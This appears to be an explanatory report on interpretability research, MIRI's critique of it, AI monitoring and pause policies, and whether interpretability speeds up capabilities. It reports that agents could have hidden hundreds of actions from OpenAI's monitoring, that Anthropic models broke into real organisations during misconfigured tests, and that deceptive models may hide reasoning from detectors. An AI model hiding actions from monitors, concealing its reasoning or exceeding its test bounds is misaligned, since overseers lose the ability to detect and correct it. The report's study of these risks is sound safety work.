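Interpretability doesn't seem to have triggered any of these pauses, but OpenAI has since given it a role in deciding when to stop. In OpenAI's new monitoring system, classifiers first read the model's activations at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

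If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

This rule deals with part of the problem at OceanGate, where work continued because nobody had shown that the readings meant danger. At OpenAI, staff have to show that an alarm is false to continue. But the rule applies to a particular activity, such as one training run, and doesn't specify when the company should stop developing a model altogether. The process is also slow compared with the agents being monitored. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, so with another 30 minutes for the decision,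 an agent could have an hour to act.

The alarm also has to cover everything the agents do. On 22 October, Redwood Research and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

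### Anthropic's pledge and the argument about competitors

Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that the company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. No warning had triggered the commitment before then. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

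The new condition makes Yudkowsky's prediction in point 26 partly self-fulfilling. Suppose two companies are a month apart and both follow the same rule. Neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, even if each has found something alarming and would gladly stop if the other did. Under this rule, a company is most likely to ignore a warning when the race is closest. The rule isn't irrational for a company that expects to be more careful than its rivals, but it means a warning seen by one company may not be enough to make it stop.

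Anthropic can still pause without having promised to. On 31 August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, so an incident apparently prompted these measures too. The measures were limited, and according to Axios, Anthropic had said in mid-August that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI's reinforcement learning pause became public four days later, and Axios noted that the two companies might end up with different release schedules as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

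OpenAI's pauses of 11 days and two weeks were probably too short to test point 26. A company can make up that much time, and its investors may see the delay as ordinary caution. Yudkowsky's argument is about a developer that has to leave a system switched off for years while others catch up. No company has done that, and OpenAI and Anthropic can each rewrite their own policies. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing "for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

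## Whether interpretability speeds up AI capabilities

Interpretability research that produces a warning may also leave developers less time to act on it. People who understand a network better can correct it more easily, but they can also make it more capable. Soares discussed this problem in 2023 in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*.

### What Soares claimed

In the post, Soares supports interpretability research and considers it some of the best work that large numbers of people can do in small steps, but he doesn't think researchers should do all of it in the open indefinitely. He guessed in 2023 that the field was not close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. If it ever learns enough to make a strategic difference, though, he expects it to stumble on serious capability improvements "before it saves us". He therefore thinks researchers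 should start working in private before then.

In 2023 he didn't ask the field to keep its work secret, because he wanted it to grow and thought secrecy would hinder that. He would like researchers at different organisations to form a network in which they share results freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thinks it is much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research, and says that anyone who favours secrecy should concentrate on that long before turning to interpretability. He admits that he has no good solution and leaves researchers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks. He says his aim is to keep it acceptable to say that there are drawbacks.

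The most important part of the argument is the claim that interpretability improves capabilities before it can make a superintelligence safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that researchers find big capability improvements once they understand 40 percent of how networks work, but can't make a superintelligence safe until they understand 80 percent. Everything they publish between those points brings dangerous systems closer without yet making them safe. If the benefits for safety and capabilities grow together, there is no such gap.

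Soares doesn't argue for this order in the post, but a commenter on another discussion did, reasoning that alignment and capabilities belong to "one tech tree", just as quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and reactors. Aiming a powerful AI at a chosen goal is probably harder than building one, so anyone who learns to aim one will have learned most of what it takes to build one. This is plausible for a complete solution to alignment, but partial understanding already has some safety uses. For example, Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested while understanding very little of the model.

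### Induction heads and two new architectures

The best-known case of interpretability helping capabilities began with research at Anthropic. Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each token in a text with the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look up what followed it. They argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

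Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this idea to improve state space models, which carry a running memory through the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. The cost of their design grows as n log n for a text of n tokens, far more slowly than n². They worked in four steps:

1. They took two toy tasks that test recall. In one, a model has to remember which token followed a special marker earlier in a sequence of 30. In the other, it has to remember several pairs and supply the missing half of one.
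2. They tested small models on these tasks. Two existing state space designs scored 35.6 and 6.8 percent on the first task, while attention scored 100 percent.
3. They concluded that the existing designs were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens across a sequence.
4. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. It scored 100 percent on the first task and 99.8 percent on the second.

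They then trained models with about 125 million weights on ordinary web text and measured perplexity:

perplexity = exp(L)

where L is the average loss per token, so lower is better. They also tried hybrids, in which two of the 12 layers used ordinary attention.

| Design | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces (an earlier design) | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
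| Transformer, for comparison | – | 20.6 (attention in every layer) |

Without attention, H3 was much better than the earlier design and nearly as good as the transformer. But with two attention layers, the earlier design also beat the transformer, and H3 with two attention layers was only 0.2 better than that. So most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer in this test didn't depend on the new layer. Fu and colleagues then trained H3 hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights, which had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size and generated text 2.4 times as fast.

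Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3 and removed attention. They used recall tasks, which they describe as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", to help choose their design. At 335 million weights, their Hyena model matched a transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less training compute. The Hyena operation was also about 100 times as fast as optimised attention on sequences of 64,000 tokens. The H3 and Hyena papers are documented cases of interpretability contributing to a new architecture and to training that takes less compute, at least in small models.

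It is less clear that the researchers needed interpretability for this. *Zoology* (2023), which also studies recall in language models, notes that researchers were already using a version of the second toy task in 2014. Anthropic's work gave the H3 researchers a reason to think the task mattered for language. One commenter on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post about H3, knew of no real advance of this kind that had persisted as models grew, and cited the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's view that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat designs based on human insight. The commenter added that if so few such advances last, past cases give little evidence of how large the rare exception might be.

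### Attention sinks and what counts as interpretability

Later research on attention led to changes in transformers themselves. An attention head, one of the units that do the comparing, gives each token a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. Even when a head has nothing useful to contribute, the weight has to go somewhere, and much of it often goes to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink and have linked sinks to extremely large activations and unstable training.

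A gate gives the head another way to contribute nothing:

y = g ⊙ Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here aᵢ is the weight on token i, vᵢ is the information the head takes from that token, and g is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input. The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of g multiplies the corresponding entry of the sum. When the entries of g are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

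According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the most effective gate reduces the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and makes training substantially more stable. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, finds that gating also helps models handle texts longer than their training texts. It adds that developers must train a gated model from scratch, and that nobody understands well how the gate changes training.

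Interpretability may have explained the capability gain from gated attention more than it caused it. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) first observed that gates made a head's output sparse, then hypothesised that this would reduce attention sinks. It suggests that training becomes steadier because smaller activations lead to fewer rounding errors. An explanation like this can still help someone design future gates.

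Such work counts against interpretability only if people use the word broadly enough to include it. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, counts it as interpretability, even though much of it is informal analysis and trial and error. He also credits close study of transformers with better ways of telling a model where each token is in a text, which helped make very long inputs possible. He presents this as an answer to the Bitter Lesson, because more computing power alone would not have fixed the older method.

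Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, use the term even more loosely. Their example is the Chinchilla paper, in which DeepMind worked out how a model's size should grow with available computing power and used the result to train a better model. That research didn't require looking inside a network. If it counts as interpretability, so does most careful research on neural networks, and the worry is no longer about interpretability in particular.

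### Debugging, training and products

A debugging tool can help a developer remove dangerous behavior from a model or improve a product. Hobbhahn and Chan, two alignment researchers, expected better debugging to be one of the main ways interpretability would help capabilities, because developers could see sooner whether a change to a model had worked. Potts gives an early example from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus developed a method to show which parts of a picture a network relied on and used it to find an image classifier that was the best of its time. Transluce's repair of the 9.11 error is a similar example for language models, though nobody has reported that it led to a better product.

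Alibaba Cloud now describes sparse autoencoders as a development tool. Its 2026 release, Qwen-Scope, uses them to find features that are abnormally active when a Qwen model repeats itself or switches languages mid-answer, and developers can use this information in training. Developers can also look for features that their data rarely activate and write examples that activate them, which Alibaba Cloud says can improve the model's rarer skills. This is the closest documented match to the debugging that Soares's readers had in mind, although the company is describing its own product.

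Interpretability can also make training cheaper by replacing an expensive grader. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability tools company Goodfire, did this to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model. Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked Gemma's claims by searching the web, and the researchers trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. When a probe flagged a claim as probably false, Gemma could keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, at about one-ninetieth of Gemini's cost.

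The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original model and did as well on standard benchmarks. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model itself becoming more accurate. Another 13 came from its corrections, and 35 from putting the corrections into the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original model with the probes, but without the new training, produced about 31 percent fewer hallucinations. Training against probes carries the risks described earlier, but the same result improves both safety and the product, which is what matters for the trade-off with capabilities.

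Steering could make models more useful too. Alibaba Cloud says that Qwen-Scope lets people control a model's output without writing instructions. Amodei has pointed out that opacity keeps AI out of work where the law requires decisions to be explainable, and that interpretability could help scientists understand the patterns AI finds in DNA and proteins. Better products might bring in money to build larger models, but there seems to be no public data showing that interpretability has had this effect.

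Mckernon and Shovelain worry most about AIs that use interpretability on themselves, because an AI that can understand its own workings could improve itself faster. They therefore consider interpretability tools for humans much safer than tools for AIs. That distinction is becoming hard to maintain, because Chen and colleagues' automated researchers and Anthropic's AI auditors already use interpretability tools. Those projects aimed to make models safer, but an AI that can do this work could also do it for other purposes.

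None of these cases shows interpretability greatly improving the abilities of a leading model. But companies have good reason to keep such a discovery secret, so the lack of public examples is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Whether researchers should publish

H3 started an argument among safety researchers about what to publish. In response, Hobbhahn and Chan collected considerations for and against publishing in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), and asked several researchers for their opinions. They found very few capability gains from existing interpretability work, apart from two papers inspired by the induction heads research. They warned that this might only mean the tools were still poor, since they expected interpretability to become more useful for capabilities as it became more useful for alignment.

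Hobbhahn and Chan give no general rule, but they suggest that researchers first show work with high capability potential to a small group they trust, and publish the rest widely. Nobody can withdraw an idea once it is on the internet. A new architecture based on a fundamental insight would need more caution than another probe. They also stress that a few discoveries will probably account for most of the good and harm, so someone who has published five minor results safely shouldn't conclude that a major one will be safe.

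Neel Nanda was much less worried. He wanted a large, thriving field and thought secrecy would hinder that. He said he would be surprised if his own work on grokking was directly useful for capabilities. (Grokking happens when a small network first memorises its examples and only later learns the general rule.) H3 is a partial example of toy-model research helping capabilities, though such research does seem remote from commercial systems. Fu and colleagues identified what their layer needed by testing two-layer models on tasks with vocabularies of 10 and 20 tokens.

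Another contributor, Lucius, thought proper alignment would require people to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that was roughly as good as GPT-2. He expected that much understanding to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse. He also advised researchers not to do work that was too dangerous to publish. Soares repeated that if he could coordinate everyone, he would create a large community that shared its results internally but not with the rest of the world.

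A user called 1a3orn made perhaps the best case against secrecy in the comments on Soares's post. If interpretability needs one big insight, a small group might find it in private. But if it needs good software, it will improve as cars and guns did, through thousands of people using it, complaining and making small changes. 1a3orn expected open tools to increase capabilities, but would still prefer a world where, in five years, capabilities were six months further along and everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. A closed network like the one Soares wants could do some of this tinkering, but with far fewer users.

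Both sides also point out that many more people work on capabilities than on alignment. Supporters of publishing say that each new result therefore helps alignment a lot and capabilities very little. Opponents say that most of the people who read a result will use it to build stronger models. One reply to the opponents is that capabilities researchers already have many ways to make progress, so one more may add little, whereas a single workable method could greatly help alignment. This reply is weaker if capabilities researchers run short of other ideas. A commenter on Soares's post reported an argument that they might, because trial and error gets more expensive as models grow.

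Some readers hoped that advances based on interpretability would at least produce models that people understand better. One skeptic answered that an AI built from understandable parts can still be impossible to understand as a whole. Hobbhahn and Chan also expected developers to modify any interpretable design by trial and error, making it harder to interpret.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose that a research program raises the chance of a good outcome by b percentage points but brings powerful AI m months closer, and that each lost month lowers the chance by c points. The net effect is

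Δ = b − cm

If the research adds 2 points but removes 6 months of delay, it breaks even when each month is worth 2/6, or about 0.33 points. At 0.2 points per month, the lost delay is worth 1.2 points, so the research is worthwhile. At 0.5 points per month, the loss is 3 points, so the research is harmful.

Secrecy changes both b and m. The table compares the published version with two private ones, each of which loses only one month. Without outside help, the research stays fairly productive in one private version but becomes much less productive in the other, as 1a3orn would expect. All the figures are illustrative.

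| Research program | Benefit (b) | Months lost (m) | Net effect if c = 0.2 | Net effect if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2.0 | 6 | +0.8 | −1.0 |
| Private and still productive | 1.2 | 1 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Private and much less productive | 0.5 | 1 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

If research stays productive when kept private, secrecy is the better choice whether a month is worth 0.2 or 0.5 points. If secrecy makes the research much less productive, publishing is better at 0.2 points and worse at 0.5. So people who agree about the danger of speeding up AI can still disagree about secrecy, because they disagree about how well a small group can do the research.

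MIRI disputes the benefit b throughout its case. If understanding a network better doesn't help developers fix it, and warnings don't make them stop, then 2 points may be too high for b. Potts, who is enthusiastic about interpretability, wrote in 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to, though he could list several improvements to models. Anthropic's later audits have somewhat strengthened the case that interpretability helps safety, but mainly by finding problems.

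The number of lost months, m, has probably been small so far, since H3, Hyena and the work on attention sinks don't appear to have advanced the frontier by anything like six months. Soares would accept this for 2023. He predicts that m will rise later, possibly before b does, and we can't tell from the record so far whether he is right.

The value of a month is the hardest to estimate. One commenter guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by about 10 percent, which might change the chance of human extinction by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. If powerful AI is five years away, 10 percent faster progress brings it about 5.5 months closer, so each month changes the chance of extinction by roughly 0.02 to 0.18 percentage points. At those values, the published program is worthwhile, even though the commenter was arguing for more caution.

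Amodei argued in 2026 that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, which implies a higher value for each month. If "greatly" means 10 percentage points, each month is worth about 0.4 to 0.8 points, and the published program does more harm than good. Yudkowsky's doubts about what a delay would achieve imply a lower value. If people would waste the extra months, research that uses them up does little harm.

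## Which kinds of interpretability the critique targets and which it accepts

Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments apply to some kinds of interpretability much more than to others. The term covers reading a model's activations to detect danger, training a model on those readings, and building AIs that people could understand from the start. MIRI has tried some of this work itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think the field is worthwhile and have spent years trying to get it more money, even though Yudkowsky describes AI models as "giant inscrutable matrices".

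### The billion-dollar advice

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement on what experts understand about AI, Yudkowsky and Soares recall telling a major philanthropic foundation about ten years earlier that if it could work out how to spend a billion dollars on interpretability, it absolutely should. The foundation didn't, and Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the advice in 2025.

Their reasons had as much to do with funding as with alignment. They thought outsiders could expand interpretability much more easily than MIRI's own research, and that grantmakers could more easily tell good work from bad. Proven researchers could also start at once if someone paid them. In their experience, foundations find it very hard to give money to "weirdos", and funding interpretability wouldn't require that. The advice shows that Yudkowsky and Soares think the field is well worth funding, but not that they expected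 it to solve alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement that reading an AI's thoughts is "helpful, but it's not a solution." When they began working on alignment, they expected people to find out how intelligence works while building it, and they thought alignment would be difficult even then. In their view, reading a modern AI's thoughts would take people only one step back towards the slightly easier problem of aligning an AI whose workings they understand.

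Soares described what a solution would take in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), where he responded to Nanda's list of ways interpretability could help. He thinks interpretability would solve the hard problems only if all of these were true:

- The tools still work on fairly difficult concepts after an AI has suddenly become much more capable, a change he calls the "sharp left turn".
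- The AI turns out to have an architecture that makes it especially easy to aim at a chosen concept.
- The tools give people such a deep understanding of the AI that they can use it to do the aiming.

Soares is sceptical of all three. To explain his doubt about the tools, he imagines someone scanning mammals' brains throughout their evolution. Their tools might decode vision well in every species up to the primates, then become nearly useless once humans invented language and began to reason about topology. But he says better tools would help even if they fell far short of these conditions. He expects interpretability to serve some other plan as a "force-multiplier", Nanda's phrase for one of the benefits on his own list.

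### Six kinds of work

The table sorts the critique by how people use interpretability. The third column contains this report's assessment of each objection against the experiments so far, so Yudkowsky and Soares might not agree with it.

| Kind of work | MIRI's main objection | How strongly it applies | What MIRI authors say it could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations as an alarm | A clean reading can't rule out a plot, and an alarm doesn't tell anyone how to remove one | Strongly against trusting a clean reading, weakly against stopping after a bad one | A warning, and a way to find flaws in an AI that people had designed carefully |
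| Reading the chain of thought | A model can leave out or misstate its reasoning | Moderately now, and more strongly if models do longer reasoning without writing it down | Evidence about whether AIs can think in steps that people can read and change |
| Training on the readings | Training favours bad thoughts that the detector misses | Very strongly if the detector misses many cases, much less if it catches nearly all of them | Some better thoughts, mixed with better-hidden bad ones |
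| Editing a model's internals | Deleting a deceptive thought leaves the preferences that produced it | Strongly against deleting deception, less strongly against replacing the goal | Repairs to particular errors, and perhaps a first step towards aiming an AI |
| Reverse-engineering towards a theory of minds | It is too slow, and it may improve capabilities before it makes AI safe | Strongly if powerful AI is near, weakly if people have decades | A foundation for a science of artificial minds |
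| Building systems that are legible by design | Few of the arguments apply, but nobody has found a way to do it | Weakly in principle | AIs that people could align in the first place |

Soares has more hope for editing than his book's remarks on "deceptive" parts suggest. In the 2022 post, he called Wentworth's research on whether all minds share a common format for concepts an attempt to solve the actual problem. That research is important to Wentworth's idea of retargeting an AI's search. Soares doubts that people could use such a format to understand an alien mind, but he says that identifying an AI's concepts in a way that survives changes in its thinking would be "step one" in aiming the AI. He warns that he was responding to his own simplified versions of other people's plans.

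### MIRI's search for a legible kind of AI

The 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* distinguishes three approaches to transparency. In it, "interpretability" means making machine-learning systems less opaque, "open agency" means building more transparent agents out of parts that remain opaque, and "new paradigm" means switching from systems like today's to a more transparent kind.

In 2017, MIRI began looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be as widely applicable but transparent from the beginning. It also looked for parts of thinking that people could make very transparent without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Soares justified this research by arguing that even if researchers made current systems much more robust, an AGI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice".

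The researchers wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and kept the technical details private. They weren't trying to compete with machine learning, and Soares said their algorithms wouldn't be classifying images any time soon. He judged progress by what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without continually talking nonsense by accident. He acknowledged that people would have to judge this progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

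In 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon. But in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Progress had also been too slow given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some of their colleagues kept trying to make the research work.

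MIRI's arguments are weakest against building legible AI, which MIRI tried and failed to do. Its failure is some evidence that the task is very hard, but weak evidence about what a much larger effort could do, since MIRI spent only about $7.4 million in total in 2020. Because MIRI kept the details private, outsiders can't tell which of Soares's explanations is right.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

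MIRI's next experiment was less ambitious and closer to open agency. In November 2021, MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which aimed to train language models to write out their thoughts while telling a story (MIRI, 2021). It used text adventures, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Writers would produce whole games and add the dungeon master's thoughts at each step, such as who is shouting in the distance and what the player is probably wondering.

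MIRI wanted about 100 games, each with 1,000 steps and roughly 300,000 words. It estimated that writing these 30 million words would take 20 author-years. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games and another $1 million to anyone who showed they could produce 100 more.

MIRI planned to train a large language model on these games in two modes:

t ~ p(t | h)

s ~ q(s | h, t)

One mode, p, would learn to write the next thought, t, from the history of the game, h. The other, q, would learn to write the next piece of the story, s, from both h and t. Because q also receives the history, it could learn to ignore the thoughts, which would then look informative without affecting the story. MIRI's proposed test, changing a thought and seeing whether the story changes sensibly, would catch this. MIRI also wanted untrained observers to be able to predict the story from the thoughts.

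Soares wrote that he didn't have much hope for alignment plans that depend on an AI having human-readable thoughts. He and Yudkowsky still wanted a project to test how far modern AIs could have such thoughts, because many other researchers' plans relied on it. They didn't consider the project better than Olah's work on looking directly inside networks, which MIRI said "deserves all possible dollars that can be productively spent on it". MIRI first tried the project in private because it might improve AI capabilities, but made it public when the work went too slowly and other people published related results.

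MIRI closed the project in May 2024. MIRI had hoped to get a useful dataset and to find someone who could build an organisation to produce it, but its *May 2024 Newsletter* says it achieved neither. Machine learning had advanced by then, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be worth having.

Later that year companies began releasing reasoning models, which do something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that these thoughts are much more readable than anything else inside a model, but they call the text misleading and say an AI has plenty of other places to hide what it is thinking. Other people have therefore largely answered the question MIRI asked in 2021. Modern AIs can do much of their reasoning in readable steps, but nobody can guarantee that the text contains all of it.

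### Hubinger's eight levels

Evan Hubinger, who wrote up Olah's views in 2019 and was later a researcher at MIRI, put much more hope in interpretability than Yudkowsky and Soares did. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022), he says he can only imagine feeling good about humanity's chances if people have powerful tools for seeing how training changes a model. Without them, developers would have to get a model's internal structure right on the first try, and he is very sceptical that people can get almost anything right that way. The same doubt leads Yudkowsky to expect failure, but Hubinger treats it as the main reason to build the tools.

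Hubinger distinguishes between explaining a particular part of a model and showing that a property is absent from the whole of it. To call a model safe, an inspector has to establish something like

∀x ¬D(x)

which means that no part x of the model has the dangerous property D. Explaining many parts one at a time doesn't establish this, because the danger may be in a part nobody has looked at or in how the parts interact. Hubinger uses this distinction to arrange the field's problems in eight levels, roughly from easiest to hardest:

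1. Understand most of the important parts of a finished model.
2. Understand how training produced those parts.
3. Build tools that still explain the parts correctly when developers train on their output.
4. Find out whether a property exists anywhere in a model that isn't trying to evade the tools.
5. Understand how training produced such a property.
6. Train on what the tools report about the whole of such a model without spoiling the tools.
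7. Detect deception in a model that is trying to evade the tools.
8. Train that deception away.

Hubinger agrees with much of MIRI's critique. He writes that level 4 tools would find problems without a reliable way to fix them. If people found deception by luck with level 1 tools and changed the training to avoid it, they would have no reason to think the deception was gone rather than just undetectable. But he doesn't accept that every tool must fail under training. He expects gradient descent to be easier for tools to withstand than a deceptive model, because gradient descent is a simple process that works in small steps people could learn to follow.

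Hubinger thinks level 6 would put a solution to alignment solidly within reach, provided developers also knew what kind of model they wanted. Tools at that level couldn't detect deception, so developers would use them to prevent something that deception requires, perhaps by training a model never to plan far ahead. This works only if deception can't arise in another way, and Hubinger admits that a model with short-term plans might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

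In 2022 Hubinger said there had been essentially no progress on level 3. FAR.AI has since found conditions under which training with a lie detector makes models mostly honest, but only on a task where the researchers had a label for every lie. So Hubinger's plan would answer MIRI if it worked, but nobody has shown that it does.

In his 2022 post, Soares objected to another of Hubinger's ideas, which was to find a training method that makes AIs both capable and aligned, then give it to everyone. Soares argued that this assumes a solution to the hard problem and adds two more steps. He also said he had trouble finding anything he recognised as a plan in Hubinger's writing.

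### A science of artificial minds

Soares has called mechanistic interpretability "an important foundation stone" for a science of artificial minds that people may one day develop. He thinks humanity is very unlikely to align a smarter-than-human AI without such a science. He says AI researchers once tried to develop a theory of how minds work, but most now train huge networks on huge amounts of data without understanding the result.

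He also suggests two signs of real understanding. Researchers might write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained AI does and that nobody previously knew how to write. They might also predict strange failures in advance instead of discovering them by trial and error. This standard is higher than explaining a model's behaviour after the fact but lower than knowing the meaning of every number, as Deep Blue's engineers did.

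Such a science could be useful even if governments stopped the development of more capable AI. Soares imagines several research teams that have passed these tests and hold competing theories of how scaled-up AIs would think. Officials could listen to the scientific consensus and decide who may build a slightly more capable system to test a theory. He isn't enthusiastic about trusting a bureaucracy with this, but he thinks a civilisation might survive it. Without a theory, officials would have to choose between companies that each have some reassuring test result, and he expects them to choose badly.

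Besides the risk of speeding up capabilities, Soares worries that a theory may fit every laboratory result and still fail when people rely on it. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but it would give wrong results for a spacecraft sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

The very long halt to frontier AI development that MIRI wants would remove much of its objection to reverse-engineering. MIRI (2024) wrote in its April newsletter that its strategy update that year had made public communication and policy change its top priority, because it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement on such a halt. A halt of several decades would give interpretability researchers the time that Yudkowsky and Soares think they lack. While it held, it would also make any discoveries of theirs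 that improve capabilities less dangerous.

### Two misreadings

Some critics have complained that Yudkowsky talks as if interpretability research didn't exist. He says people have no idea what happens inside AIs, but researchers have explained parts of them. His defenders reply that he has repeatedly praised Olah's work, and that nobody could write by hand the algorithms a large model has learned. One critic answered that a person can know a lot about a video game without being able to program it. The critic has a point, because Yudkowsky's wording denies even partial knowledge, and researchers who can change a model's answer by swapping "spider" for "ant" clearly have some. But although Yudkowsky overstates people's ignorance, he doesn't call the research worthless.

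Some sceptics do go nearly that far. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a widely discussed 2023 post, rejects most of the 20 benefits on Nanda's list. It argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, especially countering deceptive AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think too few people work on interpretability, and they don't claim to know a better tool for reading an AI's thoughts.

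MIRI argues against relying on interpretability, together with current training methods, to make a superintelligence safe, so it is also a misreading to take its arguments as refuting every use of interpretability. They are compatible with developers using a scan to find out whether a model has recognised a test, or to decide against releasing it. The objection to training on a detector doesn't apply if developers keep the detector out of training, and *Deep Deceptiveness* is partly a request for more interpretability. Optimists who cite a successful audit are therefore often defending something that MIRI accepts.

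### What Nanda and Potts still dispute

Nanda agrees with MIRI that interpretability is unlikely to provide highly reliable checks on a superintelligence, and he wants it as one layer of defence among several. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, though it still needs people. In this respect he is less enthusiastic than MIRI, but Yudkowsky and Soares mostly compare interpretability with the vastly larger effort to make AI more capable, so both views could be right.

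Nanda and Soares have similar doubts about interpretability, but Soares sees them as a reason to stop building more capable AI, while Nanda prefers to choose more achievable projects. In 2022 Soares complained that interpretability researchers were aiming too low, because few seemed to be seriously trying to understand an AI well enough to reshape it in the time available. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has since lowered its aims further, because it found ambitious interpretability out of reach.

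Christopher Potts of Stanford University has answered several sceptical claims, including that nobody can understand neural networks in any meaningful way. He replies that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't discouraged by their task. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison to suggest that interpretability is hard. Biochemists know far more about organs than anyone knows about the inside of an AI, even though they can't read out the position of every atom. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that biochemistry is much older and has had far more funding. The comparison therefore can't show what interpretability would achieve with the same advantages, which is one reason to fund it.

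Potts and MIRI agree that AI needs scientific theories. Potts compares working without them to structural engineers working without models of wind shear. He also concedes a lot to sceptics of interpretability's value for safety. In 2025 an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit, and interpretability research didn't reveal the problem in advance. Potts would have found the case for using interpretability for safety much more convincing if it had.

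Potts recommends that interpretability researchers diversify away from AI safety, partly to persuade colleagues who doubt the field's value. MIRI values the field mainly for what it could do for safety, and Soares worries about capability gains, so he would presumably be uneasy if the field moved towards improving models.

Potts and Yudkowsky disagree most about what to do in the meantime. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely first on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. Yudkowsky also expects the tests to fail, but he thinks the first serious failure with a sufficiently capable system would kill everyone. Potts's plan is sensible if the tests start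 to fail noticeably while AIs are still too weak to do irreparable harm, and if interpretability is good enough by then to replace the tests.
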